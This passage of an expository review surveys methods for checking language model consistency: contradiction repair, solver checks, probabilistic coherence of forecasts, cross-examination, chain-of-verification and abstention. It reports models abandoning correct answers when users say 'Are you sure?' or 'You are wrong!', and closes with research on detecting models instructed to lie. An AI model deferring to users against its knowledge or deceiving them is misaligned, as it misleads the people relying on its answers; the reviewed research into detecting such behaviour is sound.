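ConCoRD requires no retraining, but it does need some questions with known answers. Mitchell and colleagues used these to decide how much to trust the NLI model relative to the original model. For the images, they used about 124,000 such questions. The best settings and the best NLI model varied by task.

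### Consistency-Guided Decoding

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* applies the same idea to recent models. Its method, Consistency-Guided Decoding, uses natural language inference to detect contradictions between a model's answers and repairs them without further training. Across 17 models, it raised set-level consistency by an average of 6.6 percentage points and accuracy on single questions by 2.8 points. The largest gain in consistency was 19.7 points, for GPT-4o.

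The gain in accuracy is better evidence than the gain in consistency that the repairs moved answers towards the truth, because a method can always remove a contradiction by changing the correct answer instead of the incorrect one. The gain in consistency may largely result from the gain in accuracy. If a model's errors were independent and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.8%, the share of ConsistencyBench sets it answered entirely correctly would rise from about 49% to 55%.

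### Belief states checked by a solver

Some newer systems translate answers into formal logic and use a solver to check whether they can all be true together. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested this on 390 "case files", each a list of premises about something such as a schedule or access to a building. For each file, the model received about five related claims and had to say whether the premises entailed each claim, contradicted it or left it open ("unknown").

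After giving each answer, the model translates it into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formula is consistent with the premises and earlier answers. If it isn't, the solver identifies a group of formulas that cannot all be true. The model is given this conflict and proposes a revision, which the system accepts if it restores consistency. The system prioritizes changing the latest answer over withdrawing earlier ones.

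In one example, a model answers that two meetings can overlap, then later that every overlap stays within the room's capacity. These answers cannot both be right, because overlapping these two meetings would exceed the capacity given in the premises. The system traces the conflict to the first answer and changes it to "unknown".

The table shows the results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Time is relative to answering directly.

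| Method | Accuracy | Consistent groups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Voting was one percentage point more accurate than checking and repair, and the same was true for each of the four other models in this test. But repair took less time and left far fewer contradictions. Repair would therefore be better for a user who needs several answers that fit together, though voting would be slightly better for a single answer.

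Consistency is high partly because the system drops a formula after two failed repairs and answers "unknown", which cannot contradict anything. The models did not abstain more often overall, as the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 16% and 19% in the two models for which Salla and colleagues report it. But many groups must have contained errors that the solver did not detect. If errors were independent and accuracy was 85%, only about 44% of groups would be entirely correct, yet 94% were consistent.

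The check misses some errors because it looks only for contradictions. If the premises leave a claim open and the model says they entail it, the belief state may still be consistent. The check also misses the error when the premises settle the claim and the model says "unknown". In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found needless "unknown" answers of this kind. They ask a model about both a claim and its negation, and two "unknown" answers are consistent with each other even when the premises settle the claim.

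A solver with an accurate translation of the premises could catch both errors by testing the claim and then its negation. If the claim contradicts the premises, they rule it out. If the negation contradicts the premises, they entail the claim. If neither does, the premises leave the claim open. This works only when the premises contain everything relevant, as in a puzzle or a set of regulations. For general knowledge, a system has to rely on the model's other answers. *LogicVault* (2026) describes a system of this kind that keeps a lasting store of a model's past answers in logical form and checks each new answer against it.

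### Mistakes in finding the relations

A reliable repair depends on correctly identifying how the answers are related. Salla and colleagues' system translated about 93% of answers correctly. If mistakes are independent, about 30% of groups of five answers contain at least one mistranslation. Salla and colleagues found that these mistakes led the system to fall back on "unknown", which avoids a false contradiction but can discard a correct answer.

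Comparing answers in pairs causes two further problems. First, it misses contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are considered together, like the one about the giraffes and Martians. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, measured the effect on sets of sentences that included such cases. OpenAI's o3-mini detected inconsistency with an F1 score of 0.66 when it compared pairs and 0.92 when it was given the whole set.

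The second problem is that false alarms accumulate. Ten statements form 45 pairs. If a detector wrongly reported a conflict in 1% of pairs, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 36% of consistent sets of ten (1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.36).

Song and colleagues also trained a small model to judge whole sets. It scored 0.98 on new sets of sentences like those in its training data, but only 0.51 on sets of questions and answers, about what guessing would give. Training on both kinds raised the score on questions and answers to 0.97 and lowered the score on sentences to 0.94. A detector that scores well on a benchmark can therefore fail on a different kind of text.

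A large model can also raise false alarms when it judges whole sets. In *LogiConBench*, GPT-5 recognised 97% of contradictory groups of five statements but wrongly reported a contradiction in 22% of consistent groups, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 66%. A repair system that relied on either judge would often change answers that didn't conflict.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, try to avoid both problems by searching for the smallest groups of conflicting claims. Their system, QXR, first asks a language model whether a whole set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, QXR tests parts of the set until it finds a group that becomes consistent when any one claim is removed. It then deletes a small number of claims to break the conflicts it has found, and repeats until the model finds no more. QXR kept substantially more valid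 claims than asking the model to judge the whole set at once.

The search also takes far fewer calls to the judge than checking every pair. With a perfect judge, the number of calls needed to find a conflict among k of n claims grows in proportion to k log n. For three claims out of 64, k log₂ n is 18, whereas there are 2,016 pairs.

Checking parts of a set separately would not be enough, because every part can be consistent when the whole set is not. For example, ten houses might stand in a circle, each painted red or blue, with one claim for each pair of neighbours that their colours are either "the same" or "different". Going round the circle must lead back to the original colour, so the claims are consistent only if an even number of them are "different". Reversing any one claim makes a consistent set inconsistent, yet any nine of the claims could still be true together. He and colleagues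 use the mathematical equivalent of this puzzle to show why large sets can be hard to judge.

QXR is meant to keep as many claims as possible, so it can delete true ones. If three documents give the same wrong date for an event and a fourth gives the right date, the smallest repair is to delete the right date, as a majority vote would.

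## Checking whether stated probabilities fit together

For many questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, the best available answer is a probability. A single probability between 0 and 1 rarely turns out to be clearly right or wrong, but several together can conflict. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, at least one figure is wrong whether or not it rains. Such conflicts vary in size, and figures of 60% and 41% would conflict only slightly.

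Probabilities are coherent if they obey three rules. No probability is negative, a certain event has probability 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities.

### De Finetti's theorem

One way to find incoherence is to treat probabilities as prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the event a probability of 0.51 should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for 51 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns probability 0.51 to both a claim and its negation. They would pay $1.02 for the two tickets, but exactly one will pay $1, so they lose two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

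The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets priced at those probabilities makes a profit in every outcome. If the probabilities are coherent, every bet has an average profit of zero according to them, so no combination of bets can profit whatever happens. More surprisingly, every incoherent set of probabilities allows a sure profit, however subtle the conflict.

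Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a search for the best set of bets covers everything the rules of probability imply about a given set of answers. So a model that passes this test cannot fail any other coherence test on the same answers, whereas a list of separate checks might miss a conflict.

### Guaranteed profit as a measure

Andrews and Sarkar use the theorem to measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are. They list the possible outcomes in enough detail that each one settles every event in question. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor who buys bᵢ tickets on event i gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in outcome j, and a negative bᵢ means selling tickets. The measure is

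L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest such profit that any allowed set of bets can give. The total number of tickets must be limited because a bettor could otherwise double a sure profit by doubling every bet.

In one of the paper's examples, a model forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. Suppose a ticket on each range sells for the model's probability and pays 1 if the return falls in that range. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for a total of 0.2611, and sell a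 third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps about 0.011.

The measure is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast:

L(p) = min over π of [ max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ]

Here π is a coherent set of probabilities for the outcomes, and (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability it implies for event i. The distance between two forecasts is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. In the example, raising each of the first two probabilities by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent, and any other repair would change at least one of them by more. The two formulas are equal by a theorem in game theory. This also explains the harder half of de Finetti's result, because an incoherent forecast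 is some distance from every coherent one, and the distance to the nearest one is a sure profit.

Spreading the correction evenly over the three forecasts only measures how much they conflict. The whole error may be in one of them.

### Coherence and accuracy in stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular date. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The model forecast each event in a separate conversation, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Including the variations described below, the study used 365,100 queries.

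The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Incoherence varied about a hundredfold, from 0.0021 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means the nearest coherent forecast was typically 0.2 percentage points away for the first model and 20 points away for the second. Average Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

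The range of accuracy could hardly have extended much further at the top, because nobody can predict the next day's return well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that a forecaster who always gives an event's true long-run frequency b can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b). If stock returns followed a bell curve, that score would average about 0.205 over the 14 events.

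The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models' training data extends past the test period, so it may include the outcomes. A model that had memorized every outcome would be perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent, so memorization could produce such a correlation. But scores this close to 0.205 suggest that the models memorized little.

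### What makes forecasts less coherent

Most of the study's further experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Its forecasts were less coherent when questions linked two stocks, or two or more days. Part of this effect is automatic, because adding events to a set cannot lower the guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely logic connected them. The guaranteed profit was higher in the more closely connected sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. These increases are small, but the model's average in the basic test was only 0.002.

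Irrelevant remarks had larger effects, in some cases increasing incoherence about tenfold. The researchers added a short note from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a comment that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and from one saying the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A number like this can cause incoherence if the model moves every answer towards it, because an event and its opposite can't both have a probability near 70%.

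A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but instructions to count those frequencies and start from them made the forecasts less coherent, as did a news headline about the company.

Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced incoherence, while pairing less closely related events increased it. When the model forecast all 14 events in one answer, incoherence almost disappeared. The legal experiment with GPT-5.4 had a similar result. In both cases the model could fit its answers to one another, so coherence within one response is weaker evidence about the forecasts than coherence across separate conversations.

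Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Repeated sampling therefore could not remove most of the model's incoherence.

All of these tests can be run before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found average guaranteed profits between 0.007 and 0.008.

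### Early checks on forecasts

Fluri and colleagues ran some of the first such tests on language models, in 2023. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events and applied four checks:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one.
- Paraphrases of a question should get the same probability.
- Forecasts of some quantities should move in only one direction over time. For example, the predicted men's 100-metre record for 2040 can't be slower than the one for 2028.
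- Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

The table shows how often each check found a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, GPT-4 was prompted to work out the opposite question and answer both questions together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, also answering the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
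| Opposite events | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable. For opposite events, a strong violation means that the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

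GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule. The special prompt nearly eliminated strong violations for opposite events but did not help on the other checks. A model can therefore learn to pass one test of coherence without its forecasts becoming more coherent in general. The researchers also asked the identical question four times and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

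### Coherence as a predictor of accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten checks and compared the results with how accurate the forecasts turned out to be. They also measured incoherence by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but against a market maker who changes the price as the bettor trades. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the profit is

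V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give V ≈ 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum that is also 0.1 away from one, but they give V ≈ 0.06. V is higher for the second pair because a small change matters more near certainty. For example, an event with an 11% chance is eleven times as likely as one with a 1% chance. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give both pairs the same score.

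The tests used questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check for opposite events on 58% of the market questions. The next table shows how strongly incoherence on some of the checks correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive figure means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

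| Check | Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either event | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
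| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the simpler check for opposite events predicted it well on only one. The study compared fewer than 15 forecasters, many of them versions of the same model, so the individual figures are imprecise.

### Why the more coherent answer need not be right

Models with more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate, but this may simply be because capable models are better both at forecasting and at keeping their probabilities consistent. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare their consistency checks with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49.

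Even a perfect correlation between consistency and accuracy across models would not show which of two particular answers is more accurate. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.50 and its opposite 0.50, while another gives them 0.85 and 0.20. Only the first model is coherent, because its probabilities add up to 1, but if the event happens, both of the second model's forecasts were closer to the truth. A forecaster who answered 50% to everything would pass the checks for opposite events and for paraphrases without knowing anything about the events.

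As with contradictory statements, a conflict between a model's probabilities doesn't show which one is wrong. If a model assigns rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.4, lowering either the first to 0.6 or the second to 0.3 would restore coherence.

Evidence about individual answers has to come from comparisons within a single model. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, made such comparisons for seven recent models, using problems with known correct probabilities. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and each source may be careful or careless. A model can estimate the chance of closure directly. It can also estimate how likely one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is to be careful, and how likely closure is in either case. The correct figures fit together as follows:

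0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

In separate conversations, the model gave a 25.8% chance that the Gazette is careful, an 11.4% chance of closure if it is, and a 37.4% chance of closure if it isn't. Potash compared the model's direct estimate of the chance of closure with the one calculated from these three answers.

The two estimates differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and by more for the other models. Within every model, the direct estimate tended to have a larger error when the gap was larger, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly unavoidable, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But even when the estimates nearly matched, the direct one had an average error equivalent to 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%, depending on the model.

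The gap was therefore a useful warning, but it did not show which estimate to trust. Among problems with a large gap, the calculated estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all problems, it was closer less than half the time for every model.

Potash also reworded some of the questions to see whether the gaps were stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps persisted more across wordings.

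### Whether correcting incoherent forecasts improves them

Software can always replace incoherent probabilities with coherent ones, much as a solver repairs contradictory yes-or-no answers. A suitable correction is certain to improve the total score. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, and the software changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. The sum of the two Brier scores, where lower is better, falls from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't.

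This guarantee covers the two forecasts together, but a user usually wants to know about only one of them. If the event happens, the correction worsens the score for the original question from 0.25 to about 0.30, and only the forecast for its opposite improves. Whether correction helps on the original question depends on which of the model's answers tends to be better, which we can learn only by comparing them with outcomes.

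Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, whose Brier score on the news questions was 0.185. Correcting each forecast against the model's answer to the opposite question worsened the score to 0.204, while using a paraphrase instead improved it to 0.176. Using conditional forecasts, such as the chance of the event if some other event does or doesn't happen, improved it to 0.172. The researchers concluded that correction did not reliably improve accuracy. Nor did it reliably improve coherence on other checks. Four rounds of correction against opposite questions cut the average violation on that check from 0.036 to 0.004 but raised the average over all ten checks from 0.030 to 0.046.

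Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. GPT-5.1, which could search the news, first made a forecast for each question. Another model wrote related questions, such as the opposite question or a more general version, and GPT-5.1 forecast these too. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and gave revised probabilities. The researchers had trained this smaller model on past questions with known outcomes to be both coherent and accurate.

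On 1,587 new questions, the revised forecasts had a 9.3% lower Brier score, and three measures of incoherence fell by 82 to 90%. The table compares this method with other ways of revising the forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of ordering rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
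| Nearest coherent forecast | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The ordering rules require, for example, that a candidate's chance of winning by at least 5% is no greater than their chance of winning by at least 1%. The two methods that removed every violation were less accurate than the two that left some, and one of them made the forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues gave their trained model the conflicting probabilities without the reasoning behind them, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same improvement as moving to the nearest coherent forecast. Most of the improvement therefore came from the evidence in that reasoning.

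## Having the model question its own answer

In self-interrogation, the model or a second copy of it writes the questions used to check its answer for consistency. These questions can be tailored to the answer, unlike a fixed set of rules or rewordings. The risk is that the same misconceptions shape the answer, the questions and the judgement of the replies.

### Asking whether the answer is true

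The simplest follow-up is to ask the model whether its answer is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, had models propose an answer and then judge it, with the probability they gave to "true" serving as the score. In a suitable format, larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so about 70% of the answers they rated 70% likely were right. On open questions, models judged an answer better if they first saw many of their own sampled answers, perhaps because these showed how much their answers varied.

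A model can give an answer and then judge it false, because finding the best answer and judging whether it is true are different tasks. Suppose a model is asked who painted an obscure portrait and considers 20 painters, giving one a probability of 0.3 and each of the others less than 0.05. That painter is the best answer but is more likely to be wrong than right, so the best verdict is "false". Doubting one's own statement need not be a contradiction. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assertion and Belief* that both halves of "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true at once.

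If a model firmly judges its own answer "false", exactly one of the answer and the verdict is right. If the verdict is "true", both are right or both are wrong. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this link in a method called LaaB. One small classifier reads internal signals, such as activations, from the model's answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Another does the same for the verdict. Training on labelled answers includes a penalty for estimates that violate the link. For example, if the first classifier gives the answer an 80% chance of being right and the model's verdict is "false", the second should give the verdict a 20% chance of being right.

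Mi and colleagues tested four open models on four sets of questions. On average, the models' own verdicts classified 62 to 78% of answers correctly, depending on the model. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples, classified 69 to 77% correctly, and a classifier that used only activations from the answer classified 75 to 80% correctly. Adding the logical link between the answer and the verdict improved this classifier by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. The link adds a second set of internal signals but no new labels, since the verdict and the correctness of the answer together determine whether the verdict is right. LaaB needs access to these signals, so people who use a model through a company's website can't apply it.

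### Cross-examination

More detailed questions can show whether an answer fits with the model's other answers. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, based their method on the cross-examination of witnesses. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, tests it. The two can be copies of the same model with different instructions.

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions that would help to check it.
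2. The examinee answers them.
3. The examiner reads the replies and either asks follow-up questions or stops. The exchange ends after five turns at most.
4. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it gives no clear decision, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claimed that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. When questioned, it said that Roman emperors did not commonly wear beards and that no known record or painting shows Augustus with one. The examiner rejected the claim.

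When ChatGPT examined its own claims on four sets of factual questions, it rejected 71 to 77% of the wrong ones. Of the claims it rejected, 75 to 85% were wrong. Asking it whether it was sure exposed only 18 to 36% of the wrong claims. Repeating the examination three times and taking the majority decision raised the share of wrong claims rejected to between 76 and 84%.

It is unclear how much follow-up questions help. Cohen and colleagues report that GPT-3's F1 score on one set of trivia questions fell from 77.2 to 71.1 without them, but the 77.2 comes from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single full examination scored 72.1. If the version without follow-ups was also a single examination, the follow-ups added only one point. The researchers also did not establish that the examiner's decision depends on the replies, since the examiner could be judging the claim from its own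 knowledge.

Cross-examination often fails when the examinee's errors are consistent with each other. In about 80% of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong reply, compared with about 14% when the claim was true. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners and, when questioned, replied that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners with four edges meeting at each, but the two wrong answers were consistent because both are true of a cube.

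### Working back from the answer to the question

An examiner can also give the model the answer and ask what the question was. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, developed a method that does this:

1. The model sees several examples of questions with their answers, then answers a new question, such as which actors appeared in a certain film.
2. The software reverses the examples, so that each answer comes before its question, and adds the model's new answer at the end.
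3. The model writes the question that should follow. It does this five times, at increasing temperatures.
4. Another model turns the original question and the five reconstructions into lists of numbers (vectors) that represent their meaning.
5. The software measures how similar each reconstruction is to the original and flags the answer if the average is too low.

If q is the vector for the original question and q₁, …, q_K are those for the K reconstructions, the score is

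S = (1/K) Σᵢ (q · qᵢ) / (‖q‖ ‖qᵢ‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. An invented cast list probably doesn't belong to any real film, so the reconstructions should mention various films and the score should be low.

Yehuda and colleagues compared this method with SelfCheckGPT on questions about films and books, using three models. When the model that gave the answer also reconstructed the question, the AUROC was higher than SelfCheckGPT's in five of the six comparisons, by at most 0.035. When all three models reconstructed the question, it was higher in all six, by 0.025 to 0.056. Adding other models also made the rewording check more reliable.

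The method works only if the answer identifies the question. An author and a year do not identify a book if the author published two that year, so the model could reconstruct the wrong title even from a correct answer. The method can also miss a misconception that affects both the answer and the reconstructed question. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may answer "Sydney" and then correctly reconstruct the question from that answer. Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that consistent falsehoods can escape their check, just as a suspect's can survive repeated police interviews.

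### Checking a draft without seeing it

A model that sees its first answer while checking it may repeat the mistake. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters. In the paper's method, a model writes a draft, plans questions to check the facts in it, answers them and then revises the draft. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

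The researchers compared several versions of the checking step, using Llama-65B. In the joint version, the model plans and answers the questions in one prompt that contains the draft. In the two-step version, it answers them together in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt. The final version adds a prompt for each question in which the model compares the new answer with the draft. The table shows the percentage of listed names or stated facts that were correct. An automatic fact-checker scored the biographies.

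| Version | People by profession and birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36 | 21 | not tested |
| Factored | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft improved the results on all three tasks. The checks helped because the model could often supply facts that it had failed to use in the draft. Only about 17% of the people in its first lists belonged there, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

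The revised lists were more accurate mainly because they were shorter. On the birthplace questions, the two-step version reduced the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. In the biographies, the best version seems to have removed about half of the false facts but only about one in 20 of the true ones. These estimates come from multiplying the average number of facts by the share that were correct.

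Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. In the factored version, 22% of entries on the category lists were correct with open questions such as "Where was she born?", compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

Using separate prompts takes more computation. For a draft that leads to ten verification questions, the joint version takes three prompts, the two-step version four, the factored version 13, and the version with a comparison for each question 23. The separate checks can run at the same time, so the wait need not grow as much as the computation.

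Hiding the draft stops the model from copying it, but the draft and the checks still draw on the same knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the model may therefore confirm its own mistakes, especially in specialised fields where it needs detailed or recent information.

### Answers that change under challenge

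A user who doubts an answer usually just asks the model whether it is sure. The model then sees both its earlier answer and the user's doubt, and either can influence its reply. Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested this in *Certainty robustness* by asking four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. They challenged every answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, with "You are wrong!", neither of which contains any information about the question.

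| Model | Right at first | After "Are you sure?" | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | After "You are wrong!" | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 | 7 | 166 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 | 6 | 114 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 9 | 10 | 49 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 6 | 12 | 77 | 14 | 18 |

Saadat and Nemzer found that GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked if it was sure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong. Each was much more stable under the other challenge, so whether a model keeps its answer can depend more on the wording of the challenge than on the model's knowledge. They suggest that training on human ratings leads models to defer to users, but they did not test this. Newer models have since replaced most of those in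 the study.

The researchers also asked each model for its confidence from 1 to 100, and averaged the figures, counting those for wrong answers as negative. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 69.0, which they take as a sign of good calibration. But it answered 84.5% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 69.0 by claiming complete confidence every time (84.5 − 15.5). GPT-5.2's score of 42.7 is more informative, because complete confidence would have given it only 33. It must have stated lower confidence, on average, when it was wrong. But it gave up most of its right answers when asked if it was sure.

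Older models often had the opposite problem. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT reaffirmed most of its wrong claims when asked if it was sure. Asking the question again in a new conversation avoids both problems, because the new conversation contains neither the earlier answer nor the user's doubt about it.

### Questioning the model before it answers

Another option is to question the model before it answers, and let it abstain if its confidence is too low. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a method called Chain-of-Self-Questioning. The model lists the information it needs to answer the question, then rates its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1. If the average is at least 0.9, it answers using the pieces it accepted. Otherwise it abstains. This takes three prompts instead of one.

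Şenol tried the method with 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models answered 13.1% of the questions wrongly. With self-questioning, they answered 87.6% of the questions, abstained on the rest, and got 8.9% of the full set wrong. If they had abstained equally often but at random, they would have got about 11.5% wrong, so the ratings helped identify the difficult questions. But 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the same model had answered correctly with ordinary reasoning.

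For every 100 questions, the method avoided about four wrong answers and gave up about eight right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right one does good. Şenol also tested five of the models on 300 questions that people had typed into Google. The method did much better on these, avoiding about 14 wrong answers per 100 questions and giving up about three right ones.

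One variant of the method also checks the finished answer for contradictions and abstains if it finds any. It got the same share of the multiple-choice questions wrong, 8.9%, and answered slightly fewer of them. The variant differed in other ways too, but there is no sign that its contradiction check helped. The multiple-choice test may also be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Eight of the 11 models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when they answered directly, so the test barely distinguishes weak models from strong ones.

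### Detecting lies

A model may also give a false answer when it could give the right one, for example because it was instructed to deceive. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count a false answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. This definition relies on an inconsistency between two contexts, since a mistaken model gives a wrong answer in both. But if the instructions to lie are hidden, a user can't remove them to see how the model would otherwise answer.

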